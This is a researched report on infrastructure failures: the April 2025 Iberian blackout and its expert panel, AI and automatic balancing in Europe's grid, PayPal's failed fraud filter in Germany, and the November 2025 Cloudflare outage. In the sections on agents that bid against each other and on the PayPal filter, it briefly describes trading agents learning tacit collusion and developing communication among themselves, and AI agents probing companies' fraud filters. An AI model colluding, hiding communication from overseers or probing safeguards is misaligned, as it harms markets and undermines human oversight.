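The same delay appeared abroad. Traffic from Orange Maroc, a Moroccan telecoms company, fell sharply about 90 minutes after the blackout and stopped entirely some three hours later. Its service was only gradually returning the next day, according to AFP's *Morocco internet slowly returns after Spain power outage* (2025). One reason Morocco was exposed, Mitchell (2025) writes in *Spain Power Outage Uncovers Limitations of Region's Internet Resilience*, is that servers in Spain host 90% of the 1,000 web services Moroccans use most. The Canary Islands, Spanish territory off the African coast, kept their electricity, but customers of several mobile brands there lost service, probably because the networks rely on equipment on the mainland, according to Canarian Weekly's *Orange, MasMovil, DIGI, and Yoigo customers in the Canaries left cut off*.

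The blackout cut off phones in Greenland. Three remote towns, Qaanaaq, Ittoqqortoormiit and Tasiilaq, had no telephone, text messages or internet for about six hours on 28 April, according to the Danish High Commission in Greenland (Rigsombudsmanden i Grønland, *Orientering nr. 9/2025*, 2025), which cited the telecoms company Tusass. The towns communicate by satellite through a ground station on Gran Canaria. The High Commission wrote in its summary that the station itself shut down, but Tusass told it that the cables serving the station run through Spain, where some equipment had stopped working. heise online's *Blackout in Spain actually cut satellite connections in Greenland* likewise reported that the station stayed on. Tusass's explanation is more credible, since the Canaries never lost power. Greenland's authorities have no powers over cable equipment in mainland Spain, and they probably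 did not know beforehand that a town's phone service depended on it.

### The expert panel

EU rules rank grid incidents on an Incident Classification Scale, from 0 for minor events to 3 for a blackout, and require an expert panel to investigate incidents of scale 2 or 3. Iberia had already had a scale 2 incident in July 2021, when the peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid for about an hour and some customers lost power, according to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe*. ACER is the EU agency that brings together the national energy regulators.

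ENTSO-E set up the 2025 panel on 12 May, two weeks after the blackout. Its 49 members came from transmission system operators, regional coordination centres, national regulators and ACER. The rules gave the chair to experts from unaffected operators, Kaschnitz from Austria and Richárd Balog from Hungary, so that the affected operators would not lead an inquiry into themselves. The regional centres also had to investigate, and their findings went into the same report, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*. This improved on 2006, when each regulator could question only its own national operator.

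The scale counts a high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, according to the section on it reproduced in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL* (2026). In Spain the voltage was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds, so it did not count, and neither did the oscillations. An authority that judged a grid's safety by the number of violations would have missed both. DSO Entity, which represents Europe's distribution companies, objected that the scale may treat an incident too lightly when a transmission operator loses 9% of its load but one local company loses all of its own. It also asked for seats on future panels.

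The panel investigating the blackout met 16 times. It published a factual report on 3 October 2025 and its final report 326 days after the blackout (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026). Portugal and France supplied their data on time, but generating and distribution companies in Spain were reluctant to share theirs, citing confidentiality. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E's leaders wrote to the Spanish energy minister asking for help (*Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2025). They stressed the panel's legal mandate to collect data but could only request the minister's assistance, which suggests that the mandate gave the panel little power to compel private companies.

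The panel could not establish why several plants disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. According to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), some clocks did not agree closely enough to put events in order, and the operators could not see parts of the system at all. Outside researchers had even less data. *April 28th 2025 Iberian Blackout*, an analysis by Lara, Kroposki and colleagues from a US national laboratory, notes that the operators had not released their official measurements and relies on readings from elsewhere in Europe.

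The full list of the report's recommendations in Power Magazine has 23 items, of which 21 are new and two amend earlier ones from the investigation of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. The Portuguese government also gives 23. Digital Substation gives 21, probably because it counts only the new ones, and ECO News gives 22.

Most of the panel's recommendations follow directly from the causes of the blackout. Generators should respond to voltage, reactors should switch automatically, and Spain should keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts. Grid operators should check relay settings at power plants and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on a normal day. The panel also wanted a permanent framework for sharing data, with the records of a major event available within 24 hours, and voice links that work for at least 24 hours without public telecoms networks.

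The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. Carvalho said that Portugal had already carried out or planned 90% of them, and Red Eléctrica said much the same of Spain. Experts had already recommended better voltage support after the 2024 incident. In April 2026 another panel concluded that overvoltage had also blacked out North Macedonia, Balkan Green Energy News reported.

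### What faster control could have changed

The panel's diagram of root causes does not include AI. Some early disconnections remain unexplained because fault records are missing, but nothing the panel found suggests that a trained model was involved. The automation involved was simple: relays with fixed thresholds, inverters with fixed ratios and a direct-current link on a fixed setting.

More automation of the same kind would probably have helped a lot. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. A controller that connects reactors when voltage passes a threshold needs no training data, and a solar plant can adjust its reactive power to the voltage at its own terminals without waiting for a control room. Panel members told journalists that the technology was ready. The thresholds would still have to be chosen carefully. On 28 April the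 voltage dipped and recovered repeatedly during the oscillations, and reactors with badly chosen thresholds might have switched on and off with every swing, disturbing the grid each time.

AI could plausibly have been more useful earlier in the morning, since the voltage in Spain had been fluctuating noticeably from 10:30. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) points out that standard calculations of a failure's effects ignore the overvoltage relays inside power plants, through which this cascade spread, and proposes a method that includes them. A trained model might speed up such calculations or estimate how much power unmonitored rooftop panels are producing, but its warnings would depend on accurate data about relay settings. A model that assumed Spanish plants would stay connected up to the required voltage would have shown a margin that did not exist. E.ON Netz made a similar mistake in 2006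 when it used a wrong figure for one line. A model also could not have learned the pattern from European records, because the continental grid had never had a blackout of this kind.

Another risk is that an AI system in control of the switches, if trained mostly on shortages of generation, would learn to cut demand whenever frequency falls. In Spain, that would have pushed the voltage up. Testing should catch this if the testers think to simulate overvoltage.

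The greater danger may come from AI outside the control room. The panel warned about power plants that change their output abruptly, for example when solar plants shut down because prices have turned negative. If many owners leave that decision to models that receive the same prices and have learned similar responses, thousands of megawatts could go offline within the same few seconds. Each shutdown would be allowed, and a grid operator who checked the plants one at a time would see nothing wrong. The panel recommended smoothing such changes through connection rules or controller settings, which would limit the damage whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI model made the decision.

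## AI and automatic balancing in Europe's shared grid

The Spanish blackout was a voltage failure, and voltage is mostly local. A shortage of power, however, lowers the frequency in every country on the shared grid. Fixed-rule software corrects the frequency without human approval, and some of it has worked across borders since 2011. AI affects this process through the forecasts that influence how much correction is needed, and through the trading programs that sell the power used for it.

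### From a lost power station to 50 hertz

If a large power station in Poland stops, consumption exceeds generation. The missing energy comes from the spinning generators across the continent, which slow down slightly, lowering the grid's frequency. Within about 30 seconds, power stations and batteries in every country, known as frequency containment reserves, automatically raise their output in response. They stop the fall but leave the frequency a little below 50 hertz.

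Poland is then responsible for bringing the frequency back up, using frequency restoration reserves. The Polish operator's controller compares the power crossing the country's borders with the schedule, allowing for the power Polish plants are adding to support the frequency. If Poland planned to import 2,000 megawatts and is drawing 2,300, its error is about 300 megawatts. According to ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), such controllers take a new measurement every four to ten seconds and send instructions to the plants under contract. If the error persists, staff call up manual reserves, which take at most 15 minutes to start. Some countries also keep slower replacement reserves.

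Operators in continental Europe may let the grid's frequency stray more than 0.05 hertz from 50 hertz for up to 15,000 minutes a year. In 2025 it did so for 13,922 minutes, or about 2.6% of the year.

### PICASSO, an auction every four seconds

Each country used to run its automatic restoration reserves by itself, so Austria might pay a plant to produce more while the Czech Republic paid one to produce less. An older netting platform cancels such opposite needs between its members. PICASSO, the European platform for these reserves, started working across borders in 2022. It does the same and also lets operators use cheaper plants abroad. TransnetBW, one of the four German transmission system operators, runs it on behalf of all the others. Each round goes as follows:

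1. Every operator sends in its need, which is the automatic reserve it is already using plus its remaining error.
2. The platform cancels opposite needs. If Austria is 200 megawatts short and the Czech Republic has 150 too many, only 50 remain.
3. It covers the remainder with the cheapest bids on a common list, as far as the lines between countries have room.
4. It sends each operator a correction. The national controller adds this to its own figure and then instructs the plants in its own country.

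PICASSO runs a round every four seconds, or 21,600 a day. In ENTSO-E's *Update on Balancing Platforms* (2026), the operators estimate that it produced an economic gain of more than €464 million in 2025, when nine more of them joined. Estimates for all the European balancing platforms together range from about €1.2 billion to the €1.9 billion on ENTSO-E's *Balancing Market Dashboard*, so the benefit is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

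The platform also sets a price in each four-second round. Countries with spare capacity on the lines between them form one price area, and everyone there who provides extra power receives the price of the most expensive bid selected. If the list holds 300 megawatts at up to €150 per megawatt-hour and one more megawatt at €12,000, an increase in need from 300 to 301 megawatts raises the cost of that round from about €50 to about €4,000.

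### Italy leaves and comes back

Terna, the Italian operator, joined PICASSO on 19 July 2023. The price that Italian companies pay or receive when they depart from their schedules soon began to spike, both up and down. The Italian energy regulator, ARERA, opened an inquiry in October. ARERA's *Report on the Formation of Imbalance Prices* (2024) found causes both in Italy and abroad.

In the German and Austrian bid lists, most of the power was offered at gently rising prices and a small last slice at extreme ones. A temporary cap of €15,000 per megawatt-hour applied in both directions. The operators had asked for a lower limit before the trouble began, but ACER thought that would conflict with EU law and agreed only to the temporary cap. From June to October 2023, the price passed half of that cap in 757 incidents, each lasting between four seconds and 15 minutes. In every incident, at least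 one provider was so large that the others could not have met the need without it.

Terna's own needs made the problem worse. Italy often had more power than planned, and in 43% of the rounds in which Terna asked for less generation, it asked for a larger cut than it had reserved at home. On 4 August 2023 one such spell lasted 157 minutes. Before PICASSO, any excess that the netting platform could not cancel would have remained as an error on the border until slower reserves corrected it. PICASSO instead bought the rest abroad at any price, because operators could not set a maximum. This pattern accounted for about 98% of the rounds with negative prices in Italy.

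The algorithm also did not account for how quickly a plant can change its output, so a need that lasted four seconds could set the price based on a bid from a plant that had no time to respond.

ARERA concluded that the spikes did not reflect a real shortage, because Terna still had slower reserves to call on. ARERA could not rule on the foreign bidders and could only report them to their own regulators or to ACER. It did have power over Terna, which it told to suspend participation by 15 March 2024. Terna left at 9:00 that morning, according to ENTSO-E (2024).

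The Italian grid stayed physically connected to its neighbours throughout. In July 2024 ACER approved the operators' proposed changes, which let an operator set a maximum price for any need beyond its own reserves and made prices depend more on the plants that had actually received instructions. ARERA's *Deliberazione 29 luglio 2025 364/2025/R/eel* (2025) records that on 21 March 2025 the regulator told Terna to rejoin as soon as possible, since EU law requires participation. Terna aimed for the end of July but rejoined on 25 November 2025, after just over 20 months away, according to *Results* (2026), a notice from the Italian market operator GME.

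The case is a useful precedent even though it did not involve AI. Italy found that a shared algorithm was harming it, left with about two weeks' notice and returned after the rules had changed. It could leave easily because Terna's own controller had kept running, and PICASSO only adjusts that controller's input.

A country that comes to depend on a shared balancing platform is less able to cope when the platform is unavailable. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined the continental grid on 9 February 2025, but technical issues at PICASSO kept them off the platform until 16 April. They had to rely on their own reserves, and their balancing missed its quality targets. Nobody lost power as a result, but an operator that had let its own controller and reserves run down could have had serious difficulty balancing its grid.

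### Which AI tools act alone

Forecasting is the most common use of AI in balancing. Models trained on past weather and output predict wind and solar generation and demand for the hours ahead, and operators use the predictions to decide how much reserve to buy. People see these numbers but don't check each one, and a scheduling program may use them directly. AI assistants in control rooms gather information or suggest actions, and staff make the decisions. The American Genesis Mission funds tools of this kind.

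The AI that acts without human approval is mostly on the traders' side of the market, since real-time control by AI is still rare among grid operators. Programs such as Tesla's Autobidder schedule when a battery charges and discharges and send its bids to the market, within limits that the owner sets. Prices change too often for a person to approve each bid.

### Five countries and one forecast

Suppose that five countries each get their forecast wrong by a typical 1,000 megawatts (measured as a standard deviation), and that nobody corrects the errors before the power flows. If the errors are independent, some countries' surpluses will partly offset others' shortfalls, and the typical total is 1,000 × √5, or about 2,200 megawatts. If all five use one forecast that makes the same mistake everywhere, nothing cancels and the typical total is 5,000 megawatts.

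Most real cases fall between these two. If r is the correlation between any two countries' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the typical total error is 1,000 × √(5 + 20r).

| How the five errors are related | Typical total error |
|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 2,236 MW |
| Slightly correlated (r = 0.2) | 3,000 MW |
| Three countries share one forecast, two share another, and the two forecasts err independently | 3,606 MW |
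| Fairly correlated (r = 0.5) | 3,873 MW |
| Identical (r = 1) | 5,000 MW |

Grid operators in continental Europe have traditionally sized their containment reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, the worst combination of outages they expect. ENTSO-E's *All Continental Europe TSOs' proposal for assumptions and methodology* (2025) describes a newer method, which the operators added to their common agreement in December 2025. This method starts at 3,000 megawatts, simulates the grid's frequency, and adds 100 megawatts at a time until the reserves are expected to run short no more than once in 20 years.

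A shared forecast error of 5,000 megawatts would not necessarily black out Europe. The 3,000-megawatt reserve is for sudden losses, whereas a forecast error builds up over hours. If the error took two hours to reach 5,000 megawatts, it would grow by about 42 megawatts a minute, and traders could buy or sell power as newer forecasts came in. Restoration and replacement reserves would cover most of the remaining imbalance.

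All five countries would need those slower reserves at the same time. PICASSO saves money partly by offsetting one country's surplus against another's shortage, but here the imbalances would all be in the same direction. The platform would move up the common list towards the extreme bids, so the most likely early sign of a shared forecast error is a jump in prices across several countries. If a large power station then failed, the grid would have fewer reserves left to replace it.

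EU sizing rules do little to guard against this. They require each area to hold enough restoration and replacement reserves to cover its own imbalances at least 99% of the time, based on its past records. If each of the five countries ran short 1% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would run short at once about one time in ten billion (0.01 to the fifth power). If their errors were identical, this would happen one time in a hundred. Records from before the countries bought the same forecast would not reflect this higher risk.

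Slow imbalances in several countries add up. In 2023 continental Europe missed its frequency target after long deviations that spring, mostly caused by too much power. ENTSO-E found that Bulgaria and France contributed most, but that other areas also contributed. It did not attribute the deviations to a shared forecast, but an error in one would affect the grid in the same way.

The argument for AI is that its forecasts may be much better. Suppose a new shared model cuts the typical error in each of five countries from 1,000 megawatts to 700. Each country, considered alone, is better off and buys less reserve. If the five errors are identical, they add up to 3,500 megawatts. That is worse than before if the old errors were independent, but better if they already had a correlation of 0.5. Weather fronts cross borders, so some correlation surely existed already, and my guess is that a much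 better shared model often reduces the combined error. But a national regulator could not tell whether it had by checking its own country's accuracy, which improves either way.

AI could also help operators act earlier. During those 157 minutes in August 2023, Terna was using fast automatic reserves to absorb a prolonged surplus. A model that predicted the surplus half an hour ahead would have given staff time to call manual reserves, which is one of the remedies ARERA asked Terna to look into. The model would not need access to the controls, and if its forecast were wrong, the automatic reserves would still be available.

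### Agents that bid against each other

Most of the worry about AI agents in power grids comes from hypothetical scenarios. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe a scenario in which many agents trade and manage power in a smart grid, a network where devices and control systems constantly exchange data. They look for risks that arise from the agents' interaction and can't be found by examining a single agent, and they identify four patterns: herding, tacit collusion, chaotic markets, and communication that the agents develop among themselves.

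The April 2025 panel feared herding by solar plants that shut down together when prices turn negative. Thousands of batteries with similar software could likewise start charging within the same few seconds. Batteries can also run out, and if they all follow the same strategy, they may all be empty on the same evening.

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. PICASSO's price spikes required even less coordination. A provider risked almost nothing by offering its last few megawatts at a very high price, because its cheaper bids won anyway. On the rare occasions when the platform needed those last megawatts, the high price applied to all the provider's power. A program that learned from its own profits could well discover this strategy by trial and error, in several countries at once. Caps and maximum prices limit the damage whether a person or a program wrote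 the bid.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. Darius and colleagues warn that a mistake in an AI-run grid could cause a widespread blackout, but they argue from hypothetical cases, and no such blackout has happened. Simulations are somewhat more realistic. Since 2019 the French operator RTE has run competitions in which learning agents try to keep a simulated grid working, though these mostly test one agent at a time, not many with competing aims. Extreme bidding and overlapping imbalances have both occurred, but neither depended on AI. There seems to be no documented case of interacting AI agents causing a grid disturbance.

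### What the regulator in Rome can see

ARERA's experience is a good test of how much a regulator can see, because it had a strong reason to look. Terna could give it the needs, reserves and prices for individual four-second rounds. For foreign bids, it relied largely on ENTSO-E's quarterly reports, which gave figures such as the average price of the most expensive 5% of bids in each country. ARERA also tried to explain the rounds in which prices rose above anything Italian plants had offered. In about half of them, the price did not seem to fit the platform's published rules, and ARERA called for further investigation. A learned algorithm would be harder to check than the platform's, which was fixed and publicly described.

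ARERA can ask Terna which forecasts it buys, how accurate they have been and what the contract terms are for updates. But ARERA has no right to examine a foreign supplier's model, and it would not learn from Terna that operators in Austria and Slovenia had bought the same one.

Trading algorithms are a little more visible to regulators. Since a 2024 revision, REMIT, the EU law against abuse in energy markets, has required companies that trade by algorithm to notify ACER and the regulator of the country where they are registered. That regulator can demand a description of the trading strategy and its limits. If a company registered in Denmark bids in Italy, the Italian regulator, ARERA, can see the bids but has to ask the Danish regulator about the software behind them.

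Even the national data can be wrong at first. In March 2026, GME republished the results for Italy's first five weeks back on the platform because Terna had corrected them.

The PICASSO platform is best placed to detect errors that are correlated across countries. It receives the needs of all its members every four seconds, so its logs would show whether the errors of five countries had begun to move together. Regulators could ask for that analysis without seeing anyone's model. The analysis would not identify the cause, so each regulator would still have to ask its own operator whose forecast it uses.

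## PayPal's failed fraud filter and the German banks, August 2025

In late August 2025 the American payment company PayPal had a failure in its fraud filter and sent millions of suspicious direct debits to German banks. Several banks then refused all payments from PayPal, including legitimate ones. PayPal runs its European business under a licence from Luxembourg, so most of the people harmed lived outside its supervisor's country. The company blamed an ordinary programming error, and nobody has said publicly whether the filter used machine learning.

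### How a direct debit works

PayPal often collects customers' payments by SEPA direct debit, just as the gym in Austria collects its fee from an account in Spain. The customer first gives PayPal a mandate authorising the collections. PayPal keeps a record of it and sends its collections in batches.

The customer's bank sees the amount, the collector's name and a reference number for the mandate, but it can't tell whether the mandate is genuine. The scheme compensates by making debits easy to reverse. Customers can demand their money back within eight weeks without giving a reason, or within 13 months if they never authorised the debit. The bank can also return a debit without a request from the customer for a few days after it settles. A separate SEPA scheme for debits between businesses has no eight-week refund, so the payer's bank has to check the mandate beforehand.

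Checking every consumer debit that way would be a huge job. Direct debits made up 14% of the 77.7 billion non-cash payments in the euro area in the first half of 2025, according to the ECB's *Zahlungsverkehrsstatistik für das erste Halbjahr 2025* (2026), which is about 60 million a day. Banks therefore rely on large collectors to screen their own debits.

PayPal has particular reason to screen payments carefully because it lets people pay as guests by entering a bank account number. BornCity's *PayPal fraud via "guest account"; German consumer advice center warns* describes how fraudsters enter other people's numbers. Even people without a PayPal account can be victims.

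### From Friday evening to September

The filter failed on Friday evening, 22 August, and stayed off until Monday morning, according to *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy KPMG that does not name PayPal but clearly describes this case. PayPal also wrote on its help page that the interruption happened at the weekend, according to the South Tyrolean news site stol.it. While the filter was off, PayPal passed on its debits unchecked. KPMG reports that a few were for several hundred million euros each.

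KPMG found that the banks' own fraud checks were poorly suited to the problem. The checks looked for oddities in a single customer's payments, such as an unusual amount, and few banks had a working rule for a sudden surge of bad debits from one large collector. Staff also rarely reviewed alerts at weekends.

On Monday, 25 August, banks noticed the debits. Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank (Helaba) and DZ Bank blocked all PayPal payments, according to heise online's *Paypal*. The Association of German Banks said only that its members had responded differently, as Meyer reported in The Register on 28 August.

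It is less clear when the blocking ended. The savings banks' association said that its members' customers had felt the problem for some hours on Monday and that payments had run normally since Tuesday morning. KPMG gives a later timeline, in which banks saw the full extent on Monday evening and analysed it on Tuesday. heise online found that a PayPal payment through the savings bank in Gütersloh still failed on Tuesday evening, and in its article *Paypal problems still not over*, customers reported rejected debits up to Wednesday. Most likely the savings banks lifted their general block on Tuesday and rejections tailed off over the next day or two.

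The public learned of the blocked payments on Wednesday, 27 August, when the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that they totalled more than €10 billion. News outlets around the world repeated the figure, though Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* noted that the newspaper did not specify its sources. A banking source gave Reuters a much wider range, reported in *€10 billion in PayPal payments blocked by German banks over fraud fears* (Ersen, Knolle and Howcroft, 2025). PayPal did not give a total, but a week later it said that less than 5% of its German customers were affected, according to heise online's *Paypal disruptions*.

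| What the figure measures | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that banks stopped | More than €10 billion | Süddeutsche Zeitung |
| Payments that banks stopped | Between hundreds of millions and billions of euros | Reuters' banking source |
| Unchecked debits sent to German banks | More than €10 billion | KPMG |
| Customers affected in Germany | Under 5% of about 30 million, so at most 1.5 million | PayPal |
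| Customers affected directly or indirectly | Several hundred thousand | KPMG |

The €10 billion is hard to reconcile with ordinary shopping. Spread over 1.5 million customers, it would come to about €6,700 each. PayPal's count may leave out people without a PayPal account, but including them would hardly bring the average down to a normal amount. A few absurdly large debits could explain the total. Thirty debits of €300 million would make €9 billion, and no customer's account could have covered them. If that is how the total came about, legitimate merchants and customers were waiting for a far smaller sum. KPMG's figure offers little independent support, because KPMG names no source and may have taken it from the press. PayPal neither confirmed nor denied the number, according to a later heise online article also titled *Paypal disruptions*.

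### How blocking spread the failure

A bank that receives a million debits from PayPal and knows that thousands are fraudulent has two quick options. It can let them all through and handle refunds later, or refuse them all. Refusing protects its own customers' balances, but the harm falls mainly on PayPal, customers whose purchases go wrong, and merchants, most of whom bank elsewhere. A bank sensibly pursuing its own interest will therefore block more debits than is best for everyone.

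PayPal's own systems then made things worse for customers. When a bank refused a debit as a defence against PayPal, they recorded the customer as short of money, showed a negative balance and announced a new attempt to collect within four working days, with a bank fee added. People with plenty of money in the bank received warnings about a debt, and some were still receiving them in early September.

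Merchants had to wait for their money, and few online shops could ignore the problem because PayPal accounts for 28.5% of online purchases in Germany. According to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*, the retail group Otto suspended payments through PayPal, and Helaba checked individual payments by hand to avoid charging anyone twice. On Friday, 29 August, PayPal apologised and promised that merchants would receive the money for all legitimate transactions, but it could not say whether they would have to apply for it.

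The failure spread as a cascade, from PayPal's filter to the banks' blocks, and from there to customers' PayPal accounts and merchants' income. It also partly resembled a common-mode failure, because the same faulty stream reached every bank at about the same time. Only a few institutions had to act for the effects to become national, because Helaba processes payments for savings banks and DZ Bank for cooperative banks. A decision at either one covered the customers of hundreds of local banks.

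The banks' blocks resemble the protective relays that disconnected working power lines in 2003 and power plants in Spain in 2025. Each relay protected its own equipment but worsened the problem elsewhere. The banks' blocks were easier to justify, though, because a bank can process a blocked payment later, whereas a collapsed grid has to be restarted. KPMG also credits the blocks with preventing immediate losses.

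More selective defences would have kept much of the benefit. A cap on consumer debits would have stopped the enormous ones without blocking a €40 payment for shoes. KPMG recommends alerts for implausible amounts and repeated mandate errors, and a duplicate of each critical check to take over if the original fails. KPMG sells reviews of this kind, but the rules it proposes are simple and cheap, and none of them needs AI.

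PayPal could also have designed the filter to hold payments when it was not working. Engineers call this design "fail-closed". PayPal's filter was "fail-open", meaning that it let everything through when it broke. SEPA direct debits settle only on working days, so holding the weekend's batches until Monday would have delayed many of them by a day or so. Holding card payments at a supermarket till would be much more disruptive, because customers would have to leave their shopping behind.

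### A Luxembourg licence and German customers

PayPal Europe holds a Luxembourg licence that also covers Germany. Its home supervisor is the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator, and its host supervisor is BaFin, the German regulator. BaFin also oversees the German banks that received the debits, some of them jointly with the European Central Bank.

That week, BaFin told heise online that it knew of the incident and was in close contact with "the institutions". The German finance ministry said BaFin was also in touch with its counterparts in Luxembourg, according to TradeTheNews' *Reportedly German banks blocking PayPal payments worth in the double-digit billion range* (2025). The same week, the CSSF told Reuters that there were no major ongoing disruptions that required it to intervene, and would not comment on PayPal specifically.

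The CSSF's answer that there was "no major disruption" may have been correct by its own test. By Wednesday, PayPal had fixed the filter and savings banks were processing its payments again. The CSSF's stated aims include stability and market integrity as well as consumer protection. Professional secrecy may also have limited what it could say about PayPal. But its answer would have sounded strange to a shopkeeper in Leipzig waiting for a week's income, and the CSSF did not explain how it had weighed the harm in Germany.

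Each regulator had easy access to half of the evidence. The CSSF could demand PayPal's records of the update, the tests before it and the hours in which nothing checked the debits. BaFin could ask German banks how many debits they had received and refused, and when. EU rules require PayPal to report financial incidents to the CSSF in Luxembourg, so BaFin's knowledge of the cause depended on what the CSSF passed on and what the German banks had worked out. EU banking law lets a host supervisor take its own precautionary measures in an emergency, but only when financial stability is threatened, and a few days of rejected payments would hardly meet that threshold.

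The extent of the harm outside Germany is uncertain. The savings banks' association wrote of a "significant impact on payment transactions" throughout Europe, and the BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'* repeated this. Meyer found no confirmed reports of effects outside Germany, and Austrian media reported that banks there had noticed nothing. The association represents German savings banks and gave no foreign figures, so its claim is weak evidence of harm elsewhere in Europe. The CSSF was best placed to settle the question because it could have asked PayPal how many debits went to each country.

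A German authority can act directly against PayPal where the law looks at where effects are felt, even though financial supervision looks mainly at who issued the licence. In November 2026, for example, the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, took the preliminary view that PayPal may be restricting competition by forbidding merchants to charge customers extra for using it, according to News.at's *PayPal im Visier der deutschen Wettbewerbshüter* (2026). That case is unrelated to the fraud filter.

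### What failed, and whether it was AI

PayPal's explanation changed over about a week. On 27 August it told heise online that it had had a technical problem, not a security problem, although it had lost a security system. In early September it gave the cause as a "human programming error" that took effect with an update. KPMG wrote that the failed systems checked for fraud and validated batches of payments, and that the module for spotting unauthorised or faulty mandates was the most affected. It also wrote that it had seen no sign of human error in the validation. PayPal's admission is better evidence on that point, and KPMG may have written its account before the admission or without knowing of it.

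None of these statements settles whether the module used machine learning. Large payment companies commonly use trained models against fraud, and PayPal has long advertised its own. But a filter of this kind usually combines models with fixed rules, and a check for faulty mandates could easily consist of rules alone. The public account fits at least three different failures:

- The update disabled a set of fixed rules, and no AI was involved.
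- A trained model kept working, but the update cut the connection through which it stopped payments.
- The update changed the model or its threshold, so that it approved nearly everything.

A "programming error" sounds more like one of the first two. It would be wrong to count this as an AI failure, but nobody outside PayPal and perhaps the CSSF can rule one out.

The difference matters to other companies. If the update broke a connection, the lesson is to release updates in stages and keep the old version ready. If it changed a model, other firms would also want to know what PayPal had tested the model on, and whether a supplier had sold the same model to others. Anyone who counts AI incidents also has to guess where this one belongs. The EU's AI Act would probably not have forced PayPal to disclose the cause, since the Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but exempts systems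 that detect financial fraud.

PayPal could have sent a test debit that looked fraudulent through the filter every few minutes and raised an alarm when the filter let one through. This would have worked however the filter worked, and FirstEnergy could have tested its alarms in a similar way in 2003. Counting refused debits would have been nearly as effective, because a filter that normally stops thousands an hour and suddenly stops none is almost certainly broken.

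KPMG also describes a conceivable scenario in which criminals exploit the gap by sending a test payment, noticing that nothing stops it, and then submitting debits in bulk from fake or stolen accounts. There is no public evidence that anyone did this deliberately. AI agents would make such probing easier because they could test many companies' filters around the clock.

### What has changed since

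PayPal corrected customers' balances and, about two weeks after the failure, gave those affected €10 each, which heise online calculated would cost up to €15 million. Neither BaFin nor the CSSF appears to have published any findings.

On 3 November 2025 the Bundesbank, the German central bank, held its first round table on payment fraud, where participants agreed to set up working groups on better information exchange and the data-protection rules that affect it. Banks would be better placed than they were in August if they could warn each other on a Saturday about a faulty collector. But the Bundesbank's *Zusammenfassung des 19. Forum Zahlungsverkehr am 5. November 2025* (2025), the summary of a meeting two days later that BaFin attended, does not mention PayPal's failure. The resilience discussion at that meeting was about paying by card when the network or the power is down.

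The failure also strengthened calls for a European alternative to PayPal. Wero, a payment service owned by European banks, gained from the publicity, according to Finextra's *PayPal faces chaos in Germany after banks shut down payments*. Wero sends money by instant transfer, which the customer approves in an app, so it does not depend on a collector's filter in the same way. But by November, the chair of the Bundesbank's forum thought Wero was falling short of expectations in Germany and hardly anyone there had heard of it.

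## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025: a machine-learning component fails worldwide

On 18 November 2025, three months after PayPal's fraud filter failed and let everything through, a bot filter at Cloudflare, an American content delivery network, failed and blocked traffic. For about three hours, people around the world got error pages instead of websites, and the outage affected X, OpenAI and Anthropic. A machine-learning model was part of the system that failed, but the model itself did not malfunction.

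### How Cloudflare scores a request

Cloudflare has servers in 330 cities in more than 125 countries, according to its slides on a proposed telecoms law, *The EU Digital Networks Act* (2026). On each server, a program called the core proxy handles incoming requests and runs the security checks.

One of the checks is Bot Management, which uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a person rather than a program, or bot. The model bases the score on traits of the request, called features. The website's owner decides how to use the score, for example by blocking all requests that score very low.

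The model needs a file listing the features it should use, normally about 60. Bot operators change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

### A missing database name

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, explained the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) that the failure began with a change to the permissions on the database that produces the feature file. The change was meant to improve security, but it also let users see a second set of tables that held the same data. The query behind the file had previously found each feature once, but it now found duplicates because it looked up columns by table name without specifying a database.

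The proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features to save time. The new file exceeded that limit, and the newer version of the proxy had no instructions for handling a file it could not load, so it crashed. Prince wrote that the file doubled in size, but doubling the 60 features the model used would give only 120. Either the rows more than tripled or the file normally listed more features than the model used.

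The network kept recovering and failing again because the permission change was reaching the database's machines gradually. For a while, each new file could be good or bad, depending on which machine had run the query. Internal errors don't usually cause this pattern, so the engineers wrongly suspected a large attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely.

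| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | The permission change begins |
| 11:28 | Customers' visitors see the first errors (the review's text says 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Workarounds reduce errors in some dependent services |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation of new files |
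| 14:30 | An earlier, good file reaches the network and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare's own security tools slowed the repair because staff needed them to reach the systems they had to fix. Many customers were also locked out of Cloudflare's control panel because its login page used Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile had stopped working.

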